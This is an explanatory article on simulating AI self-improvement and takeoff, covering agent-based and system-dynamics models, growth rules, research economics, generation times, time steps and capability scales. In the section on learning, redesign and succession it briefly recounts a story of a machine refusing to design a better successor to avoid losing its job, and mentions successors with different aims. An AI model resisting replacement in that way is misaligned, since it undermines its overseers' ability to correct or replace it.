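# Simulating self-improving AI and its effect on society

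## Agent-based and system-dynamics models, and what it means for a simulated mind to improve itself

A simulated takeoff is a computer model of a society in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It would be driven by self-improvement, in which an AI system's ability helps to produce a more able version of itself or a more able successor. The modeller specifies the actors, what they can do and how ability grows, then runs the program and records what happens. The modeller can rerun the simulation as often as the computer allows, for example with five laboratories instead of two, which would be impossible with a real takeoff because it would happen only once.

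There are two main ways to build such a model, and both are much older than the present wave of AI.

### A society grown from its members

An agent-based model simulates agents, which can be people, firms or machines, each with its own state and rules. The behaviour of the whole arises from their interactions. Axtell and Farmer explain in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that the modeller does not specify this behaviour in advance, and usually writes no equation relating the state of the whole to the states of the agents.

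The standard teaching example is Sugarscape, from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. JuliaDynamics' *Sugarscape*, a public re-implementation, gives its rules in full. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges join, so an agent that walks off one side comes back on the other. Each cell can hold up to a fixed amount of sugar, which is four units on two peaks, less on the slopes and none in the surrounding desert. Harvested sugar grows back at one unit per time step. The grid holds 250 agents, each with a random range of vision (one to six cells), sugar consumption per step (one to four units), maximum age (60 to 100 steps) and starting supply of sugar (5 to 25 units). At every step, the agents take turns in random order. An agent looks along its row and column as far as it can see, moves to the nearest of the free cells with the most sugar,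 takes all the sugar there and burns the amount it needs for that step. An agent dies when it runs out of sugar or reaches its maximum age, and a new agent with random traits replaces it.

This version has no trade, theft or inheritance, yet within 20 steps a roughly even spread of wealth becomes lopsided. In the replication in Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Wealth Inequality*, the median agent ends with about 20 units and the richest with more than 150. Wealth diverges because an agent that harvests four units and burns one saves three, while an agent that burns four can never save anything, since no cell holds more than four.

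Epstein and Axtell gave their agents unequal bodies, but those differences cannot be the whole cause of the inequality in Sugarscape. *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (2021) describes a version in which every agent has the same properties, every cell has the same capacity and nobody receives an endowment. Large inequalities still appear, as Stevenson (2021) reports in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*. These results do not show that Sugarscape explains why real wealth is unequal, and Runestone Academy warns against that inference.

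### One stock, one flow and one loop

A system-dynamics model simulates a few aggregate quantities (stocks), the rates at which they change (flows) and the feedback loops between them, without representing individuals. The simplest one relevant to AI has a single stock, capability, which is a number representing how able an AI system is. Its single flow is the improvement made each month. The flow depends on the stock because more capable systems do more of the research. If capability starts at 100 and each month's improvement is 2 per cent of its current level, it doubles in 35 months and passes 1,000 within ten years. Without the feedback loop, improvement stays at two points a month and capability reaches 340 after ten years.

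Jay Forrester devised system dynamics in the late 1950s. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes its most famous use, the report *Limits to Growth*, which simulated world population, food supply and pollution to argue that economic growth could not continue in a world of limited resources. The report had an enormous political effect, and a model of AI takeoff with equally few variables could have one too once it circulates among officials.

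### What each kind hides

In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) modeled the same epidemic with system dynamics and with agents, using the same parameters, to see how the choice of method affects the results. The system-dynamics version uses equations to move a population of 200 through four stocks: people who are susceptible, incubating, ill, and recovered or dead. The agent-based version follows each of the 200 people separately. They ran it 1,000 times for each of ten combinations of contact patterns and individual differences.

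The most obvious thing the equations left out was chance. They always produce an epidemic if each case causes more than one new case at the start (the base value was about four). In the agent-based runs, the first carriers sometimes recovered before infecting anybody, and between 1.8 and 6.8 per cent of epidemics ended early, depending on the arrangement. Individual runs can also vary widely even when their average is close to the equations' result. Where a few people had most of the contacts, the epidemic peaked on day 44 on average, compared with day 48 in the equations, but 95 per cent of runs peaked anywhere between day 4 and day 75.

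Differences in how sociable people were also made the epidemic take off sooner and infect fewer people overall. Sociable people caught the disease early and spread it fast, but then could no longer pass it on.

Delay is easier to overlook. In the classic form of the equations, a person's chance of leaving a stage is the same on the first day as on the fiftieth. If a model of AI made the same assumption about training runs that last six months on average, about 15 per cent of the systems begun today would be finished within a month, which is not how any laboratory works. A modeller who notices the problem can fix it by splitting the stage into several smaller ones in a row.

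How much of this carries over to AI depends on how many actors are being modelled. Earlier studies that Rahmandad and Sterman review found that, for populations of identical members, the difference between individual-level and aggregate models almost disappears above about 100 members. Far fewer than 100 organisations train frontier AI systems. An aggregate model would average away a failed training run at the leading laboratory, even though that failure could change who wins.

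However, agent-based models take longer to run and are harder to understand, and modellers who focus on individuals often have little effort left for the feedback around them. For example, a demographic model may follow every person but still use imposed birth rates, which the modeller sets from outside. A cruder model that treats the population as a single group may make birth rates endogenous, meaning that it calculates them from food, health care and family norms.

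When the two kinds of model disagree, the method is not necessarily the cause. One team used equations to study a smallpox attack on a city and found that mass vaccination worked better than tracing contacts, while two teams with agent-based models found the opposite. Two members of the first team then put one rival team's parameters into their own equations and closely reproduced that team's results, which showed that the difference came from the inputs. The two kinds of model also overlap. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) cites a proof that every well-formed system-dynamics model has an agent-based equivalent.

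### Good's argument and the number missing from it

Most takeoff models try to capture an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

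Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is ten points more able, and each later gain is half the one before: 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the total grows without limit. Good's wording fits both cases because it doesn't specify how much each gain in ability contributes to the next, or how fast research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The argument depends on both quantities, so it needs a model that includes them.

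Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the missing number with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction dies away. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this only as an illustration, because an AI system, unlike uranium, might look for ways round an obstacle. The analogy does separate the strength of the feedback from the time between one system and its working successor, which modellers call the generation time. Good's argument does not include that either.

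The same paper sketches what people with different views of AI would have to believe about *k*. In the pessimistic case, ability rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work then yield about 6.9 units of gain, and reinvesting that gain adds less than 0.01 to the next result, so the process fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If *k* is well above 1 and the loop is short, one system may get far ahead of everyone else. As late as 2010, Anders Sandberg's survey of formal models of technological speed-up found a "notable lack" of any that dealt with an intelligence explosion.

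Modellers have since written some, using separate terms for different conditions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A model can produce self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion, so it helps to check which of the two a modeller has found.

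### Learning, redesign and succession

Good also does not specify exactly what changes when a machine improves. He recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. A machine building its replacement is a different event from a machine altering itself, and a simulation can represent either.

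Sugarscape can illustrate the differences between learning, redesign and succession. An agent that remembers where it found sugar and returns there is learning, because its behaviour changes with experience while its rules stay as the modeller wrote them. An agent that can rewrite its own movement rule is capable of redesign. If an agent can use its sugar to build a new agent to a different plan, the model contains succession.

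The purest example of redesign in the AI literature is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial (*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). Succession is closer to how companies work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AI systems producing better code and designs for the next generation, and adds that the "self" in self-improvement refers only to the structure of the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise interprets Good's idea as a technological feedback process that can involve people, automated evaluators and computing hardware together. Much current work achieves neither redesign nor succession. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents already make training and other products of research more efficient, but the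 efficiency of the research process itself stays fixed.

Learning can be quick, but the fixed rules limit it. A redesign can damage the part of the system that does the redesigning. Succession takes time and hardware, and it leaves two systems, possibly with different aims. Most published models replace all of this with one rising number, capability. That makes them short enough to solve and easy to compare with data, but they cannot represent a system that breaks, is copied by a rival or pursues different aims from its predecessor.

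### Three uses of a model

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. One use is forecasting, where takeoff models are weakest because there are no past takeoffs to test them on. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but that does not settle whether improvements in AI would lead to further improvements.

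A more modest use is to work out what follows from stated assumptions. Axtell and Farmer treat each run of an agent-based model as a sufficiency theorem, meaning that if the agents start in given states and behave in given ways, the society reaches a particular state after a certain number of interactions. One run shows that the assumptions are enough to produce the outcome, but other assumptions might produce it too. Modellers learn how general the outcome is only by running the program many times with different random draws and settings. A model can be useful in this way without forecasting anything. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when the next one will happen.

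People also build models to make their own beliefs explicit. In Epstein's view, anyone who imagines how a takeoff would go is already running a model, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked that they are consistent. Yudkowsky expects most of the benefit of formal work on the intelligence explosion to come from making beliefs explicit. The AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum went further in a 1963 essay that Holme and Tsvetkova quote. He claimed that a simulation will not run if its author forgets a necessary mechanism.

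That is too hopeful. The model's written rule sends an agent to the best cell it can see. The code that JuliaDynamics published instead looks for the richest free cell on the whole grid, and moves the agent only if a cell that rich is within its sight. The program still runs and still produces a skewed distribution of wealth. An explicit model does, however, let other people read it and find such discrepancies.

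### The decisions a modeller has to take

The growth rule comes first, because nearly everything else in the model feeds on the capability it produces. In working order, the modeller has to settle:

1. by what rule capability grows, and how much time one step of the simulation covers;
2. whether redesign is simply that growth or a search through possible designs, which can fail;
3. how many developers there are (a developer is a simulated laboratory, firm or country that builds AI and acts as one), and whether they compete or share results;
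4. whether developers can give up speed for safety;
5. what economy surrounds them, and how governments and the public respond;
6. whether the inhabitants follow hand-written rules or let a large language model write their decisions;
7. which parameters to set from measurements, and which to guess;
8. how to test the finished model and trace a result to the assumption that produced it;
9. how to represent minds cleverer than the modeller's own, if that is possible at all;
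10. which conclusions about a real takeoff the runs can support.

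## Choosing the rule and the time step by which capability grows

Most published takeoff models make capability grow by a rule that fits on one line:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k scales the overall pace. The power r, called the returns exponent, sets how strongly present capability speeds further improvement. When r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. When r is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and when r is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast.

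### One rule, several kinds of growth

Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. Every version of the rule then initially adds half a point a year, and the versions differ only in their exponent.

| Returns exponent r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite |

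With an exponent of 0, capability grows linearly. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, and at 1 it grows exponentially. Above 1, growth is singular, meaning that capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. In the last row, capability reaches 1,600 at year 3.9 and 160,000 at year 3.99.

When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity in 1 / ((r − 1) × g) years, where g is the present annual growth rate. Here g is 0.5, so an exponent of 1.5 gives four years, 1.1 gives twenty and 1.01 gives two hundred. Small differences in r therefore matter when it is near 1, but they are hard to detect early. After three years, capability is 4.0 with r = 0.9 and 5.1 with r = 1.1, a gap that a rough measurement could easily miss. After ten years it is 58 and 1,024, and only the second process will reach infinity in a finite time.

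Almost everyone who uses the rule expects it to fail for a real AI system before predicted capability becomes infinite, just as a growing population follows an exponential only until it runs short of food. The rule can still be useful if it fits well until then, because a steep curve may cover a very large range of capability even if it is accurate for only a short time.

The choice of exponent in the growth rule can determine a model's result before the program runs. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, measures capability by processor performance. Human engineers do the work at first, and capability doubles every 18 months. If humans start 100 times ahead, AI catches up after about ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, the exponent jumps from 1 to 2, and capability reaches infinity 2.2 years later.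 Misjudging the human level by a factor of ten moves this date by only about five years, but changing the second exponent from 2 to 1.1 stretches the final 2.2 years to almost 22. If the exponent stayed at 1, there would be no singularity at all. The processor data can't be used to choose between these exponents, because they come from years when humans did the engineering. Kendiukhov concedes that the present trend does not show what the later rule will be.

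Keeping the exponent at 1 is an assumption too. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power followed the same exponential even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He had imposed a growth rate, whereas Yudkowsky thought the rate should be endogenous, depending on who was doing the engineering.

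### Deriving the exponent from the economics of research

The usual argument for a particular exponent starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which describes how research produces technology. The philosopher Toby Ord restates it in a paper that also supplies most of the mathematics in the rest of this section. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

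dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The parameter λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects the duplicated results and coordination effort when people work at the same time, an effect called "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The parameter β (beta), which is above 0, reflects "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time technology quadruples.

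With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributes the exponential growth seen in practice to exponential growth in the population, and with it the supply of researchers.

AI can change the supply of researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. The amount of AI labour is then compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

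dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays constant, δ × C^λ is a fixed number that replaces k, and the equation becomes the original power rule with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the gain from extra AI researchers has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 for a fixed human workforce and 1.1 for a fully automated one.

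The same equation gives a way to look for the answer in past data. Growth stays steady only if the increase in researchers exactly offsets the increase in difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of research inputs equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency has grown faster than the inputs, λ must be larger than β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer from history whether the loop will explode.

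Papers in this field use the letter r for both a ratio and an exponent, so a modeller who borrows a value can mistake one for the other. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses r for roughly the ratio λ/β, a version of the reproduction number. For the values above, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Both have their threshold at 1, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but they are not interchangeable for calculating how fast. A program that used 1.2 as the exponent would reach infinity in half the time it should.

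Yudkowsky's version is the power rule with an exponent of 2, written in other symbols. He imagines chip designers who run on the chips they design. If computing speed doubles in 18 months at human pace, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months. He writes this as y' = e^y, where y is the time the designers experience and e^y is the speed of their chips. In terms of the speed itself, s, the equation is ds/dt = s^2. It doesn't include fishing out, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as a quantitative estimate.

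### What the substitution L = C × A leaves out

The substitution assumes that labour is the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Forethought allows for this by giving labour a weight α (alpha) of less than 1 in research and giving experiments the rest. With compute for experiments held constant, the exponent becomes 1 + λα − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 when α is 1 and 0.9 when α is 0.5. Including experiments in the model can therefore change the result from an explosion to a slowdown.

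The substitution also removes humans from the model. A program can instead add a fixed number of human researchers to L, so that the exponent starts near 1 − β and rises towards 1 + λ − β as the AI share grows. This avoids the sudden handover in Kendiukhov's model. Compute can grow too. If developers keep buying chips, k rises during the run and the simulation reaches each level of capability sooner.

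A harder problem is that A now stands for efficiency, which may explode in a model only because there are more copies of the same researcher, none more intelligent than the first. Ord suggests calling this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same criticism of models in Jones's style, which measure research on a single scale of efficiency.

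Results from this family of models therefore need to be converted from efficiency into ability before they are used in a simulated society. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, report a simulation in which fully automated software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Ord counts this paper among those that use efficiency for A. Six years is how long the equations take to diverge. When a simulated government would face an AI system that outthinks it depends on how efficiency turns into ability, so the six-year figure is a poor guide to that date.

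### Faster than every exponential, yet never infinite

Under the power rule, any exponent above 1 makes capability reach infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration, the weaker condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also requires an exponent above 1 here, so a modeller who uses the power rule can't get such acceleration without a singularity. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that this limitation is peculiar to the formula.

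He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain in capability then takes a time of 1/f(A) multiplied by the size of the gain. Adding up those times from the starting level, A₀, gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if this integral is finite and f(A) is positive at every capability level. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. In the table's r = 1.5 example, the integral is four years. Capability takes two years to rise from 1 to 4, one year to rise from 4 to 16, and one more year to rise from 16 to infinity. With r = 1, every tenfold rise takes another 4.6 years, so the integral is infinite.

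The rule f(A) = A log A falls between those two cases. The growth rate keeps rising, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential, but it stays finite at every date because the integral is infinite. Starting from 2.72 with k at 0.5 a year, capability reaches about 1,600 after four years and about 10^64 after ten. If capability starts at 1, it never grows, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

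Ord gives one way such a rule could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Kendiukhov had also noted that growth under this rule never reaches infinity, and according to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the rule for that reason. In a model without delays, however, small changes to the rule can produce a different kind of growth. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and a little fishing out can push growth below exponential.

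The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but a laboratory can measure f(A) only at the levels it has already reached. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, the power rule would imply that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, reaching about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and never becoming infinite. Kendiukhov had proposed an upward bend on a logarithmic chart as a possible warning sign of a singularity. The bend shows that growth is accelerating, but not whether capability will become infinite.

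The same difficulty affects a test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025). The paper proves that capability A must reach infinity if its growth rate is always at least aA^p, where a is positive and p is above 1, and it gives the latest date by which this would happen. A modeller therefore needs only a lower limit on growth, not the exact rule. The paper also proposes estimating p from logged data. But the data can show that p is above 1 only at capability levels already reached, and the proof requires this at all higher levels too. Ord advises treating such measurements as limited evidence and also looking at how p has been changing and how far developers can shorten the improvement loop.

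### Generation time

The rules above let every improvement take effect immediately, as if the generation time were zero. In practice, developers have to train a successor, test it and deploy it before it can help with research.

Ord first considers loops of equal length, each of which raises capability from A to A + f(A). Whatever f is, capability cannot reach infinity by a given date, because only a finite number of loops fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², which reaches infinity in finite time in the continuous version, capability grows quickly but stays finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then past three million.

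He then lets the length of the loop change and proves a theorem. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

Capability passes every level by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The first is that the generation times have a finite total. This is called the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. The second is that the gains in capability have no finite total. If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If the second fails, the gains have a finite total, and capability never rises by more than that total. When both hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date and carry capability past every level.

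A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both. Computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once AI does the research, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years, at which point speed is infinite.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the test. If the loops take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a thousand loops take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14, and the total has no limit. The gain per loop can be very small, since in Solomonoff's example adding one point of capability each time would be enough. Ord therefore concludes that singular growth depends mostly on shortening the loop and much less on increasing the gain from each one.

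Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time because it also falls when each loop improves capability by more. If a laboratory releases one model a year and each improves on the last by a larger factor, its doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays at one year.

Ord's theorem sorts processes by whether they reach infinity in finite time, which may matter little to the people living through them. He compares two loops to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. Only the second is singular, reaching infinity after about a hundred years. But starting from 1, the first passes 10^600 in a little over two years, while the second has gained only about 22 after twenty. The first would cause far more trouble for any simulated society. Ord also warns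 that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve.

### A minimum length for the loop

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops can already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it. But that covers only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains would probably run out if nothing else changed. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades.

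If Solomonoff's loop can never take less than three months, speed reaches only 32 times its starting level by year four, when the original series reaches infinity. After that it grows sixteenfold a year, which is still very fast but is an ordinary exponential. Ord considers a similar path plausible for a real takeoff, with exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as the loop gets shorter, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off as capability nears some limit.

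The three months roughly match the time it took to train a leading model in March 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A developer's frontier models came one to two years apart. According to the note, retraining would slow an explosion without stopping it, because developers can use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. If research alone needed five doublings of software efficiency to double its pace, research and retraining together would need six.

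Tom Davidson's simple spreadsheet model in the same note shows a larger effect. It assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research took 100 days to train. Capability reached infinity after about 5 months when improvements took effect at once, and after about 16 months when they required retraining. When the initial training run was 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. Capability reaches infinity because the model sets no minimum length for training. Adding a minimum removes the singularity, leaving open how far capability gets before progress settles at its top speed.

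### What one step of the program stands for

A program moves forward in steps, so it can't run a continuous rule directly. Agent-based models such as Sugarscape are built around these steps. The simplest code calculates the current rate of growth, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result to A.

With r = 1.5 and one-year steps, the program gives 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and 8.8 at the ends of the first four years. The continuous rule gives 16 at year three and infinity at year four. The program's values are lower because it updates the rate of growth only once a year, while the continuous rule raises it constantly as capability grows. Quarterly steps narrow the gap but still fall well short, giving about 8.5 at year three and 40 at year four.

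The yearly program then runs past the date when the model should have ended, giving 22 at year five and about 4,000 at year eight. At year twenty the number becomes too large for the standard 64-bit format, and the program either stops with an error or prints "inf". This overflow is caused by the way computers store numbers, and it comes sixteen years after the model's singularity.

If the modeller believes that improvement is continuous and chose yearly steps for convenience, 8.8 is a numerical error. To detect it, the modeller can halve the step and rerun the program, repeating this until the answer stops changing. Close to a singularity the answer never stops changing, so the modeller needs another method, such as making each step a doubling of capability and calculating how long it takes. In this example the first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes 29 per cent less time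 than the one before, so the total is four years. Forethought's simulation uses doubling steps too, and it also lowers the returns at each doubling so that progress stops at a ceiling instead of running to infinity.

If the year represents a real development cycle, in which a laboratory uses the same system for research until it releases the next, then 8.8 is the right answer. The continuous rule is wrong in this case because it includes improvements from systems the laboratory has not finished building. Shortening the step would then simulate a laboratory that releases models more often, without making the program more accurate.

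Jafari and colleagues derive their continuous equation from separate update cycles by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. This standard technique is harmless when the cycles are short compared with the time over which the changes of interest occur. But if the shortest possible cycle lasts three months, the equation describes updates more frequent than any laboratory could make, and the singularity comes from taking that limit.

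It is safer to use a short time step, perhaps a week, for everything that happens between releases, such as rivals' decisions and new laws, and a separate variable to record when each developer's next system will be ready. The modeller then has to decide whether a shorter cycle produces a smaller gain or the same gain. In the simple code above, halving the cycle length roughly halves the gain, whereas in Solomonoff's example the shorter cycle still produces a full doubling. Only the second assumption can lead to a singularity through shorter cycles. If a smooth curve is more convenient, the program can keep the continuous rule and make growth depend on capability one generation time earlier. Ord shows that with a fixed delay this version cannot reach infinity either.

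### A scale without an agreed unit

All these rules treat capability as a number that can double, but researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Even if they could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, they still wouldn't know how far apart to place the systems on a scale.

Ord uses chess as an example. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithms of the odds of winning, so every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds grow exponentially, by about a third each year. The same program playing the same games therefore has an exponent of 0 when capability is measured by rating and 1 when it is measured by odds.

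Other changes of scale change the exponent too. If capability follows the r = 1.5 rule, its square follows a rule with r = 1.25, and its square root follows a rule with r = 2. An exponent measured for training efficiency therefore can't be used directly in a model where A means something else, such as the value of the work an AI system does.

A change of scale is less likely to remove the singularity than to change the exponent. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date, though the two curves look very different before then. In the r = 1.5 example, capability rises from 16 at year three to 160,000 four days before the end, while its logarithm rises only from 2.8 to 12.

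Even the singularity can result from the scale used to measure capability. An AI system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right about once in 1,000. At 100 per cent the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord sees a similar weakness in the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but other AI systems could still be much more capable.

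Jafari and colleagues try to define a standard unit of capability. They average the error across a set of benchmarks, with no deduction for style or breadth, and count one unit each time that average, relative to the lowest possible error, falls by a factor of about 2.7. This gives different laboratories a common scale, but it doesn't suit the paper's own question, because the lowest possible error sets a maximum and capability on this scale can never reach infinity.

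The choice of scale also affects the rest of the simulation. Suppose a simulated government intervenes when one developer's capability is 50 per cent above its rival's. With capabilities of 16 and 10, the leader is 60 per cent ahead and the government acts. If the modeller had recorded the natural logarithms, 2.8 and 2.3, the lead would be about 20 per cent and the government would do nothing. It is better to tie such triggers to something the simulated officials could observe, such as the jobs that the leader's system can do and its rival's cannot.

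## Representing redesign as a search for better designs

A growth rule raises capability at every step, so no simulated AI gets stuck or damages itself. A modeller can instead give the AI a set of possible designs and let it search for a better one. The modeller decides which designs exist, how good each one is and how many the AI can examine in one step. The first two choices define what modellers call a landscape, because a map of the designs with quality as height has peaks, slopes and plains. If an AI with a better design can examine more designs per step, the model includes self-improvement without a formula for how fast capability grows.

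Two writers on AI forums built small models of this kind. Both doubted their results, and neither model is useful as a forecast, but the models are short enough to examine part by part.

### A mountain range of designs

In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2020) placed one AI system on a grid in which each cell is a design. The grids had one to eight dimensions and 8,193 to about 43 million cells. niplav assigned each cell a value using diamond-square, a fractal algorithm devised for drawing artificial mountains. The algorithm fills in the grid from coarse to fine, setting each new point near the average of its neighbours, so similar designs get similar values.

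Each step of the program does three things:

1. It raises the AI's resources by 0.1 per cent and sets intelligence to the value of the current design (at least 1) multiplied by resources.
2. It compares the adjacent cells and moves the AI to the best of them if that is an improvement. This is hill-climbing.
3. It checks every cell in a box around the AI and moves it to the best one there. This is brute-force search.

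The box extends in each direction by intelligence to the power 2/n, where n is the number of dimensions, so the number of designs inside it grows with roughly the square of intelligence. niplav describes the size as cubic in intelligence, which doesn't match the code, and admits that the choice is arbitrary.

The box causes sudden jumps in intelligence. Suppose the AI sits on a peak worth 20 on a two-dimensional grid, so it can see 20 cells in each direction, and a peak worth 200 lies 25 cells away. For a little over 200 steps, the only change is the background growth. Then the box reaches the higher peak, intelligence rises about tenfold in one step, and the AI can see about ten times as far.

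niplav ran the program once on each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 steps. If resources double every 18 months, as in Moore's law, a run covers a little over four years. If they double every 20 years, like the world economy, it covers 59. Nine runs contained jumps after the first step: four had one, four had two and one had three. In a four-dimensional run, the second jump made the AI about 16 times more intelligent.

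niplav's impression was that larger landscapes and more dimensions made jumps more likely, though the eight-dimensional run, whose two jumps both came early, fitted this poorly. The list of runs shows a simpler pattern. All five landscapes with fewer than 300,000 designs produced no jumps, and all nine with more than a million produced at least one. On the small ones the AI soon sees nearly everything. In a cube with 65 cells to a side, the value of its design went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in the first four steps and then never changed. On a line of 65,537 cells, an AI with an intelligence of 256 can see from one end to the other. Whether a run contained a late jump thus depended largely on how big an array niplav chose, and the memory of a laptop limited that choice.

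### Most designs are worthless

niplav listed most of the objections in the original post. Diamond-square produces values that lie close together and are rarely zero, whereas most possible programs do nothing useful and a very few might be extremely capable. The space of programs is also nothing like a grid. Since a program is a string of zeros and ones, niplav thought an infinite tree would be closer, with each program branching into the same string plus a 0 and the same string plus a 1, but didn't know how to assign values to its branches. In a later comment niplav wrote, "don't really endorse it that much anymore". niplav's own site gives the model's confidence level as "highly unlikely".

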